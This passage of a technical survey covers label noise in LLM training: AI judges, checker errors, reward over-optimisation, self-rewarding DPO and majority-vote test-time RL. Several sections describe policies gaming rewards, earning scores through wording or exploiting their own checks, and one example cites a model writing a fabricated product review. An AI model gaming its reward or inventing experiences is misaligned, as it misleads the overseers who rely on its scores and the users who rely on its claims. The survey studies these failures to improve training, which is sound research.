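Other pairs contained two bad responses, and the original annotators had no way to reject both. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) found factual errors in over 40% of a small sample of 50 preferred answers from a filtered subset of HH-RLHF. The labels on those pairs may still be right, since the rejected answers could be worse, but training on a pair of false answers teaches the policy to favour one of them.

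### Preferences from AI judges and reward models

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from studies published up to 2024. The rates ranged from 19% to 37% for crowd workers, about 15% to 41% for AI judges and 21% to 37% for reward models. The models tested are now old, and many of the studies counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with a human label, so the figures include human errors. If a judge and an annotator each independently choose the worse response 20% of the time, they disagree on 32% of pairs. A judge with a disagreement rate of about 30% could therefore be as accurate as the people who labelled the data.

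Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

For tasks with an answer key or tests, researchers can measure false positives and false negatives separately. The rates below come from studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, and J is calculated from those rates.

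| Checker | Tested on | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | Responses with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak AI judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak AI judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

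A rubric is a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The last two rows show errors on individual criteria, where an error is a disagreement with the verdict of a panel of stronger models.

Answer-matching rules mostly produce false negatives because nobody can list every way to write a correct answer. A rule may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal, but it rejects any form it doesn't cover. It accepts a wrong answer only if that answer happens to match the key. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7–14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers are often phrases, they reject 42–65% of correct answers.

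Another audit examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected. If 80% of all responses were correct and the checker accepted no wrong ones, the false-negative rate would be about 16%.

Many of these errors depend on how the checker is configured. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were provably equivalent to the answer key. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Readers can therefore learn little about a paper's label noise from the name of its checker unless the paper also reports the configuration.

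A generative judge that cannot solve the problem itself has to rely on signs such as fluent writing and orderly steps, which a language model's wrong answers usually have too. Fluent writing can also mislead human raters. Song and colleagues suggest that this is why some HelpSteer2 responses with invented citations or wrong dates received the top helpfulness rating.

Unit tests also tend towards false positives, because they run a program on only a few inputs. The original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had errors too. Tests written by a language model can instead produce false negatives. In one study of such tests for software repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

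Whether a checker more often rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones therefore depends on what it compares and how it was built. The AceMath reward model is a language model, yet it rejects far more right answers than it accepts wrong ones.

### Training on a flawed answer key

Zhu and Kang measured the effect of natural errors in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They randomly sampled 600 training examples. One researcher proposed a correction where an example was wrong, another checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 examples (62%).

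The checker in this task runs the policy's query and the answer key's query and compares the results. Suppose the question is how many customers bought a coat, but the key's query counts purchases, so a customer who bought two coats is counted twice. A policy that counts each customer once then gets no reward, while a policy that repeats the annotator's mistake is rewarded. A language model could easily make the same mistake, so errors like this may act as active wrong labels.

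Zhu and Kang used GRPO to train five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters for ten passes on either the original or the corrected examples. They tested the models on 498 other questions, 161 of which had also needed correction. Training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. Linear interpolation between the losses in their mathematics experiments at 10% and 100% wrong labels gives a loss of about 6 points at 62%, so the losses here are about what those experiments would suggest, or somewhat worse.

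Some of the difference may arise because the same team corrected the training examples and approved the test corrections, so models trained on the corrected examples could learn how this team reads ambiguous questions as well as how to write SQL. Models trained on the noisy data with a forward correction for the noise still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected examples. One 120-billion-parameter model did significantly worse with the forward correction than with ordinary GRPO on the noisy data.

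Repairing human preference data brought a much smaller gain. Song and colleagues flagged the 5% of HH-RLHF training pairs whose labels fitted worst with those of similar pairs, and used Gemini to review them. They then flipped 2,890 labels, deleted 974 pairs and trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO for one epoch. The model agreed with 68.96% of the test labels, compared with 68.45% after training on the original data. Deleting every flagged pair without the Gemini review gave 68.79%. Each figure comes from one run.

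One reason for the small gain is that the audit probably missed most of the errors. If 14.9% of the training labels are wrong, there are about 24,000 of them, and the repairs reached about one in six. Another is that the policy had learned little from the bad labels. After training on the original data, it agreed with only 41% of the labels that Gemini had found faulty, compared with 71% of those in a clean control group. In a single pass over the data, the many correct labels on similar prompts seem to have outweighed the wrong ones, as the theory predicts for early training.

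### Why optimisation raises the error rate

A fixed dataset contains the same errors throughout training, but a reward model or judge scores new outputs as the policy generates them. Training then changes the policy to raise those scores. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the scores keep rising as a result but true quality stalls or falls.

This can happen with a reward model that looks accurate. Suppose half of the policy's responses to a prompt are right, and the reward model scores each of them 1. It scores nearly all the wrong ones 0, but 1% of all responses are wrong in a way that gets a score of 3. Given one right and one wrong response, this reward model scores the right one higher 98% of the time.

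Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy weights responses by exp(score/β). Scoring a response 2 points too high therefore multiplies its probability relative to a correct one by exp(2/β), which is about 7 when β is 1, 55 when β is 0.5 and almost 3,000 when β is 0.25.

| Policy | Right responses | Over-scored wrong responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 0.53 |
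| β = 1 | 66% | 10% | 0.96 |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 49% | 1.92 |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | 98% | 2.97 |

With a strong penalty, the policy improves because most high-scoring responses are right. As the penalty weakens, a response's score matters more than how common it was before training, and over-scored responses come to make up most of the output. The average score rises in every row, so it cannot be used to detect this problem. The reward model has not changed. An audit before training would have found errors in only 1% of responses, because the initial policy rarely produced the over-scored ones.

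The reward model can also become less accurate as the policy's writing changes. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, became less accurate during reinforcement learning when researchers did not update it.

Another cited study tested a verifier that works without an answer key. Its false-positive rate was 32% on answers from a weak model and 83% on answers from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. The study compared different models instead of following one through training, but the false-positive rate would also rise if a policy wrote more convincing mistakes as it improved.

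A study of medical rubrics tracked the policy during training. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share that the policy had not actually met grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

Natural false positives do not always become more common during training. In an experiment with the incomplete MBPP tests, they inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but their frequency did not rise over 800 steps, and accuracy on other problems hardly changed. The policy can probably reuse little from a wrong program that passes three particular tests.

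### AI judges as the reward

Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their MBPP experiments with a language model that read each program and each test and predicted whether the program would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B once with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and once with a 4-billion-parameter one, then measured the results with the real tests. Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
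|---|---|---|
| Real tests (average of four runs) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter verifier | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter verifier | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the smaller verifier, the policy's true score peaked at step 39 and then declined, while the verifier's reward kept rising. That peak was well below the average peak of 0.817 that the same policy reached with 40% of groups flipped at random. Plesner and colleagues call the pattern consistent with over-optimisation. They don't claim more, because the verifier's reward came from training problems and the true score from other problems, and they did not identify a specific exploit.

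Both verifiers recognised over 90% of the correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the small one accepted were incorrect. This doesn't show which verifier was better, because each judged programs from a different policy. For example, a verifier might accept 95% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones. If 80% of the programs it judges are correct, 95% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 40% are correct, that figure falls to 76% for the same verifier. An imprecise verifier can harm training, but poor training can also make a verifier look less precise. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test both verifiers on the same programs.

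Process reward models have performed badly when used as the only reward. They can help when a policy gets every answer to a problem wrong, because checking only final answers then gives no signal. But a policy can earn a high score for steps that look good without reaching the right answer. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on a process reward fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. In another, 43% of the gain in reward vanished when researchers rephrased the policy's responses, so much of the gain had come from wording. Before the policy was trained, that reward model had resisted attacks designed to fool it. Using the process reward only when every response in a group fails avoided the problem, probably because the final answer still decided the reward in all other groups.

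The type of judge can also matter. In a comparison on mathematics, the reward from a fine-tuned generative judge began to diverge from true accuracy near step 450, while the reward from a discriminative verifier, which outputs a score without writing an explanation, did not. Policies sometimes learn to produce outputs that a judge wrongly accepts, and training can then collapse even if those outputs were rare at the start.

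Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The weaker judges did more harm than random errors would be expected to cause. When half the responses are right, an accuracy of 81% gives a J of 0.62, which should still allow the policy to learn. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 20% of groups, their policy lost only about half a point on average. The weaker judges' errors were therefore probably systematic, or more common on the policy's own responses than in the accuracy test.

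Accuracy depends on the mix of responses, so the two figures are not general thresholds. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate if 90% of responses are correct, but its J is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

### Why a more accurate verifier may add little

Several teams have replaced or supplemented rule-based checkers, with modest gains. According to Gupta and Joshi, the xVerify verifier is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reviews only the answers a rule has rejected, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. A similar combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

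Part of the explanation is that rule-based checkers already provide most of the signal. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, the theory for random errors predicts a gap between the advantages of right and wrong responses of 2.00 with a perfect checker and 1.80 with the rule-based checker in the table of error rates. Removing all of the rule-based checker's errors would therefore strengthen the signal by only 11%. The language-model verifier in the same table, which has many false positives, would reduce the gap to 1.02.

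False negatives from rules also cluster by problem, because a rule that fails to recognise the correct answer in one response usually fails to recognise it in the others. The problem then drops out of training, as it would with an inactive wrong label, and Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that losing some problems often does little harm. Other false negatives disappear without a better verifier, because the policy learns to use a format that the existing one accepts.

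Adding a verifier that reviews only rejected answers can correct false negatives, but it can also create false positives by accepting wrong answers that had been correctly rejected. The TinyV study did not report how often this happened. Accuracy tests may miss the problem because they use a fixed set of responses and often count false positives and false negatives equally. In one comparison, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better policies.

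Even a judge that applies its instructions perfectly cannot fix a reward that omits something important. In the medical study, the strong judge credited the rubric's criteria reliably, but judges not shown the rubric preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

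## Models trained on labels they produce themselves

When a policy labels its own training data, its mistakes enter the labels, and training on those labels can strengthen the mistakes. Unlike a fixed answer key, the labels change with the policy, so errors from one round can carry into the next. Researchers have mostly studied two methods. In one, the policy ranks its own responses and DPO trains it on the rankings. In the other, the policy answers each problem many times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label.

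### One round of self-rewarding DPO

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The same model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Yuan and colleagues asked the model to grade responses like a judge. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found that this works badly in models of about 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy began to fall in the first round. They instead scored each response by its implicit reward from DPO, leaving out the constant β and using the model before any of this training as the reference. The score therefore measures how much training has already raised or lowered the response's log probability. Suppose training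 on other prompts has doubled the probability of a £54 response to the coat problem and tripled that of a £52 response. Their scores are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 3 = 1.10, so the policy labels £52 as better. DPO then raises the probability of the £52 response further, and it starts the next round with a larger lead in score.

At the start of a round, labels made in this way never contradict the policy, because they are its own rankings. Dr. DPO and PLC-DPO search for wrong labels among the pairs where the policy's ranking contradicts the label, so they would detect none then.

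Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 on about 3,400 human-written examples and then ran two rounds of self-rewarding DPO on unlabelled prompts. They also ran the same procedure with rankings from an external reward model that had been improved with the benchmarks' own training labels. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks covering science, social reasoning and school mathematics. Before the first round, the averages were 80.2 for Llama-3 and 49.4 for Llama-2.

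| Source of the rankings | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 81.0 | 80.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| The policy, with CREAM's consistency term | 81.7 | 83.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| External reward model | 83.1 | 82.1 | 58.9 | 59.3 |

Llama-3 barely improved when trained on rankings it produced itself, and Llama-2's score fell by more than nine points. Llama-2 gained about ten points when trained on external rankings of its own responses, so the responses were useful for training and the model's own rankings caused the drop.

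### Consistency between rounds

CREAM's remedy is based on the idea that a model will rank two equally good responses differently from one round to the next. It ranks the responses to each prompt with both the current model and the previous one, and calculates C, the average share of pairs that both models put in the same order. It then trains with conservative DPO, giving the reversed labels a weight of 1 − C. This limits the policy's confidence, but because C is an average over all prompts, it softens every label equally, including those on which both models agree.

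Without the consistency term, successive Llama-3 models ranked only 39% of pairs the same way after the first round and 46% after the second. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. When the task was to give the date six weeks after 5 March, which is 16 April, one model ranked a response of 5 April first, and the next round's model ranked the same response third. With the consistency term, agreement was 73% after the first round and 92% after the second.

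Successive models can agree closely on wrong rankings because they share most of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that their models ranked at most about 70% of test pairs correctly. At 92% agreement, the loss uses a label error rate of 8%, but the true rate may be closer to 30%. Pairs made of the best and worst responses are probably easier to rank than the test pairs, which would narrow the gap. Measuring agreement with the external reward model instead of the previous round's model raised Llama-2's first-round average by 1.3 points and made almost no difference to Llama-3.

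### Filtering uncertain pairs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, assess each pair separately. Their method, UPO, relies less on the policy's own judgement than self-rewarding does. It uses existing preference labels to train a policy, a reward model and an "estimator", which predicts whether a pair's label is right. In each round, the reward model ranks the policy's new responses. The estimator then judges every candidate pair ten times, each time with different parts of its network randomly switched off. The uncertainty of a pair is

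entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If all ten runs give a 60% chance that the label is right, the uncertainty is zero, because the runs agree. If half of them give 95% and the other half 25%, the average is still 60%, but the uncertainty is 0.29. UPO trains mostly on pairs with low uncertainty, so it can avoid pairs on which the estimator is unstable, but it keeps any error that all ten runs make, such as a learned bias towards long, inaccurate answers.

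After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr won 13.0% of comparisons with GPT-4, up from 9.1% after DPO on the original labels. Without the estimator, it won 10.8%. Filtering mattered more in mathematics, where training on unfiltered self-made pairs lowered accuracy. Qwen2-7B scored 88.5% on GSM8K before the new rounds, 87.1% after training on unfiltered pairs and 88.9% with the full method. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 55.8%, 54.7% and 56.3% respectively. Neither model gained from a third round, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the filter misses errors in individual reasoning steps.

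UPO's published loss also includes the reversed label, with a weight of 1/(1 + P), where P is the probability of sampling the pair. Since P cannot exceed 1, this formula gives the reversed label at least half the weight on every pair. The experiments probably used a different formula, so anyone reimplementing UPO should check the loss first.

### When self-training stalls

Self-training can also plateau. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, examined this in SPIN, a method that always labels a human-written answer as better than the policy's own. In each round, GPT-4o-mini scored both answers and rated about 30% of the policy's answers as equal to or better than the human-written ones. By those scores, the labels on these pairs were wrong or arbitrary.

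The number of real errors among these depends on the standard used to judge them. One prompt was a request for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. The human-written answer was a refusal because the writer could not buy clothes, while the policy wrote a favourable review of a blouse it had not bought. Yang and colleagues present the policy's answer as the better one, but a developer who wants an honest model would keep the original label.

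They also found that the log-probabilities of the policy's answers hardly changed between rounds. They attribute this to the large gap in log-probability between the human answers and the policy's, which they argue makes the loss too small to drive much learning. But each round resets the reference model to the current policy, so every pair starts with a gradient weight of one half, however large the gap. A simpler explanation is that the pairs were nearly identical from round to round, so the policy learned little new from them.

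DNPO has GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer in each pair and adds learned noise to the reference model's predictions for the rejected one. Over three rounds of DNPO, Zephyr's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.7% to 61.2%, while under SPIN it stalled at about 58.6%. Both changes helped when tested separately. Because the relabelling uses a stronger outside model, its gain is evidence for better labels, not for self-training.

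### How majority votes sharpen a policy

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in 2025. It trains a policy on unlabelled problems, often the test questions themselves, using majority-vote labels. Each response that matches the label earns a reward of 1.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. The best policy under a KL penalty weights responses by exp(reward/β), so if the majority answer has probability p, its probability after one full update is

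p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The other answers together have probability (1 − p) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the new odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). When β is 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a majority answer of £52 would gain as quickly as one of £54.

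He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if the same answer wins every vote and its share keeps rising. The relative probabilities of the responses that give this answer do not change, so training does not favour sound reasoning over a lucky guess. They call this process sharpening and extend the analysis to rewards based on the model's confidence, such as low entropy.

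Real training takes one gradient step per vote, which moves the policy only part of the way to the formula's result. The compounding also requires each round's policy to become the next round's reference model. With the original model as a fixed reference, the best policy in the example would stay at 64% after any number of rounds. But a fixed reference does little to limit the change when β is small. At a β of 0.1, a single full update raises the answer's probability from 40% to over 99.9%.

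### Early gains and later collapse

To test these predictions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems matched or exceeded that of a run whose rewards were based on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell.

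They then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for five kinds of self-generated reward. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. The timing of collapse differs so consistently between models that He and colleagues propose it as a measure of how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR.

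Sharpening explains the early gains because it raises accuracy wherever the policy's most common answer is correct. If it acts on each problem separately, overall accuracy should converge to the share of problems whose most common answer was correct at the start. For most models this share is higher than their single-attempt accuracy, so the theorem predicts that accuracy will plateau rather than collapse.

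A collapse therefore requires something the theorem leaves out, such as changes on one problem affecting the votes on others. A policy that gave the same answer to every question would earn the full majority-vote reward, and one that drifted towards answers that are easy to agree on would earn more than before. Either change breaks the assumption that each problem keeps its original majority.

Confidence-based rewards fail in other ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, degraded most slowly.

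He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy-based reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened whatever the model already preferred.

### Why correct rewards can hide wrong labels

Zuo and colleagues reported that 92% of TTRL's rewards can be correct when only 37% of its majority-vote labels are. This is possible because most wrong responses do not match the wrong label, so they correctly get no reward. For example, if the label is wrongly £52, a response of £417 that is also wrong gets no reward. When a label is right, all the rewards based on it are correct, so the errors fall entirely on the 63% of problems with wrong labels. About 13% of the rewards on those problems are wrong, or two in every 16 responses.

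Most rewards can be correct even when they favour a wrong answer, so the 92% is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the policy answers a problem 16 times, and four responses give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote. Two responses are right, and the other ten each give a different wrong answer. Those ten correctly get no reward, so 10 of the 16 rewards are correct. But the false-positive rate is 4 out of 14, the false-negative rate is 2 out of 2, and J is 1 − 0.29 − 1 = −0.29. Under GRPO, each response with the majority answer gets an advantage of +1.73, while the right responses get −0.58, the same as the other ten wrong ones.

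A checker that rejected every answer would score higher on the same measure, with 14 correct rewards out of 16, and would reach 92% on problems that the policy solves 8% of the time. Reward accuracy is therefore of little use on hard problems unless a study also reports how often right answers earn a reward.

TTRL can still improve a policy under these conditions, because J is 1 on problems with correct labels and only slightly negative where wrong answers are widely scattered. The experiments with injected errors also produced large gains when only a minority of labels were correct. But as training concentrates each problem's answers, more of the wrong responses match the wrong label. If the number of responses matching the wrong label in the example rose from four to 12 and the right answer disappeared, reward accuracy would fall from 63% to 25%.

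### Self-made errors compared with random ones

A policy's own mistakes may do more harm than random ones at the same error rate. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this on a task where they could check every label. They trained a 14-million-parameter model on correct additions of up to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer, then trained on its own answers. In the successful runs, it reached 100-digit addition without being given any more correct answers.

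In runs that failed, errors at one length caused more errors at the next until performance crashed, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Most wrong digits were off by one, and missing digits were usually near the end. The researchers imitated these mistakes by changing or deleting some of the last three digits in a share of the training answers. For comparison, they replaced the same share with random numbers of the right length. After five rounds, the imitated mistakes had done more damage than the random numbers.

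This is likely because the model can learn "drop a digit near the end" as a rule and apply it to longer problems, but cannot learn a rule from a random number. The experiments with active and inactive labels, and Zhu and Kang's confirmation bias loop, suggest the same is true of larger language models.

The addition experiment injected imitations of the model's mistakes at a single round, so it did not compare the model's actual errors with random ones. It also tested a tiny model on a task with exact answers. The injected errors did not always lead to an avalanche, and the model tolerated more of them at round 20 than at round 5. It became less accurate over time on the problems it had learned wrongly but could still solve longer ones, apparently by treating the bad examples as exceptions.

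Agreement between separate models worked well as a filter. On a maze task, training without filtering collapsed as the paths grew longer. When Lee and colleagues kept only the answers that three models agreed on, the models progressed from paths of at most nine steps to paths of up to 30. This filter performed about as well as a program that checked whether each path was valid. Separately trained models probably share fewer mistakes than repeated samples from one policy, so this result may not extend to TTRL.

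### Small datasets

Majority-vote training can avoid collapse when the training set is small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but in every run with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three seeds. Training on the 40 problems of a competition test, without their answers, raised accuracy on that test and a different one.

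After 600 steps, a policy trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, as one trained on 512. He and colleagues suggest that the policy in the smaller run memorises a few answers without changing how it approaches other problems. Another possible explanation is that, under GRPO, a problem produces no gradient once all the responses to it agree. A run with 32 problems soon reaches that point on all of them, so training largely stops by itself.

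Training on wrong majority answers can be harmless at this scale. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong and made up over 40% of its samples. After 100 steps, none of the labels used in training was correct, yet accuracy rose on two competition benchmarks. These gains cannot have come from correct labels, and they probably have the same sources as the gains from random and format-only rewards.

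In another experiment, the model trained on single problems whose high-reward responses were mostly wrong, and it began to solve two problems it had not trained on. But these were the same two problems that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model was already close to solving them, so they may not be representative of unseen problems.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) can also collapse on small datasets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on each of six benchmarks. TTRL collapsed in 3 of the 30 combinations. Two of these were on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and involved models whose accuracy on it was below 1% before training. The study reports accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget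 instead of the best score during training, so it also shows drops in accuracy short of collapse. On 1,351 mathematics questions from another benchmark, TTRL lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%.

### What more samples can and cannot fix

A majority-vote label can be wrong because the policy's most likely answer is wrong, or because an unlucky sample produced a different winner. More samples reduce only the second problem. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that the policy is right and m the number of samples. Wang and colleagues show that the chance of the vote missing the policy's most likely answer is at most

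exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The probability that the majority label is wrong falls quickly as m grows if ρ is above one half. When ρ is below one half, the wrong answer is the most likely one, so drawing more samples makes a wrong label more likely, and the error can't be detected from the votes alone. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer to the coat problem, £54, 37.5% of the time and answers £52 otherwise. The correct answer wins the majority vote about 22% of the time with nine samples, but only about 2% of the time with 65.

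Wang and colleagues' method, PC-Dr.DPO, turns the votes into preference pairs and applies Dr. DPO's weighting more strongly where agreement is weak, which tends to make those updates smaller. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of the 30 combinations and collapsed in two. They acknowledge that it does not correct for a majority that is confident but wrong.

### Abstaining and using negative labels

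Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that GRPO makes weak majorities especially influential. If a share f of the responses matches the majority answer and earns a reward of 1, each of those responses has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is 1.0 when half of the responses match and 2.6 when an eighth do. Their method, SCRL, accepts a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. It penalises answers with less than 12.5% of the votes if the policy's uncertainty, measured by token entropy, was also above average when it wrote them.

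In the example with 16 responses, the wrong majority has 25% of the votes, so SCRL does not reward it. The right answer has exactly 12.5% and is not penalised, while each scattered answer has 6.25% and may be. If all ten scattered answers are penalised, GRPO gives both the wrong majority and the right answers an advantage of +1.29, ignoring a small entropy term. This is better than making the right answers less likely, but it still does not favour them over the wrong majority. On the coat problem, £52 has 62.5% of the votes and a lead of 25 percentage points, so SCRL rewards it just as TTRL does.

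With 32 responses per problem, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.7% across five benchmarks with SCRL, compared with 33.1% with TTRL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL raised the average from 41.6% to 49.3%, but most of that gain came from Minerva, where TTRL peaked at 14.5% before degrading and SCRL reached 41.6%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 2.8 points. SCRL seems most useful for preventing an occasional failure of this kind. It scored slightly below TTRL on Minerva with the 3-billion-parameter model, where TTRL had not failed.

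### Checking answers with tools

The filters above use only information from the policy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from running code. A verifier model turns each response into a short program, and the response counts as verified if the program's output matches the response's answer. Verified responses then get extra votes. For example, if three responses give £54, five give £52 and only the £54 responses are verified, doubling the verified votes would make £54 win by six votes to five.

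Across five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, this added between 1.5 and 2.9 points to TTRL's average on three mathematics benchmarks. The gains were larger on hard problems. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. The program can catch calculation errors, but it may copy a mistake in the reasoning. If a response takes 35% off the price of the coat, a program that translates it faithfully computes 80 × 0.65, prints 52 and confirms the wrong answer.

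A policy can sometimes check its own work when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base wrote solutions and judged whether they were correct. The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own checks, and then recovered, while true accuracy kept rising. The smaller model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. An instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, improving from just above 60% to over 80%. Checking a Countdown solution takes only arithmetic, but a policy that wrongly adds discounts together would make the same mistake when checking its answer to the coat problem.

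### Checking a small share of labels

Checking a small sample of majority-vote labels against an outside source can reveal errors even where the majority is confident, but it corrects few of them. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, correcting the errors in a random sample of 100 would fix about 30 and leave about 27% of the dataset wrong. The sample is more useful for estimating the error rate, which it does to within about nine percentage points. Repeating the check during training, or testing the policy on a few problems with trusted answers, would show whether accuracy is falling while the majority-vote reward rises.

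The labels checked should include some from problems on which the policy's answers nearly all agree, because checking only problems with weak agreement would miss the errors that SCRL and PC-Dr.DPO leave in place.

The closest training evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, where preventing collapse required an accurate checker on every second step. The errors in those tasks came from a feature that the policy could produce on any problem. Majority-vote errors are partly specific to each problem, so less frequent checking might be enough. It might also fail, because even a perfect checker cannot reward a correct answer that the policy no longer samples.

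## Whether smaller models tolerate less noise

Teams that train small models often have to use the cheapest labels, so it matters whether wrong labels also harm small models more than large ones. There are good reasons to expect that they do, but the few experiments that compare sizes have produced conflicting results, and most of them vary the model's family or earlier training along with its size.

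### Why a weaker policy could suffer more

Smaller models usually solve fewer problems, and the law of motion in *Rate or Fate?* shows why that could make them less tolerant of noise. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so that J is 0.6. If a policy solves a problem half the time, the checker rewards 40 of every 50 right answers and 10 of every 50 wrong ones, so 80% of the rewarded answers are right. If a policy solves the problem 5% of the time, the checker rewards 4 of every 5 right answers and 19 of every 95 wrong ones, so only 17% of the rewarded answers are right.

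The errors also slow the weaker policy more. Learning speed is proportional to J/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the first policy, s is 0.5 with or without errors, so it learns at 60% of its clean speed. For the second, weaker policy, the errors raise s from 0.22 to 0.42, so it learns at 0.6 × 0.22/0.42, or about 31%, of its clean speed.

| How often the policy solves the problem | Rewarded answers that are right | Speed relative to clean rewards |
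|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 51% |
| 5% | 17% | 31% |

A policy that nearly always solves the problem slows down just as much as one that rarely does, although it has little left to learn. The slowdown therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the policy, so a large model on very hard problems is in the same position as a small model on moderate ones.

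False positives slow a weak policy's learning more than false negatives do. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time learns at 89% of its noise-free speed if the checker's only error is rejecting 20% of right answers, but at 41% if its only error is accepting 20% of wrong ones. Rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting right answers, should therefore slow a weak policy less than AI judges that accept too many wrong ones.

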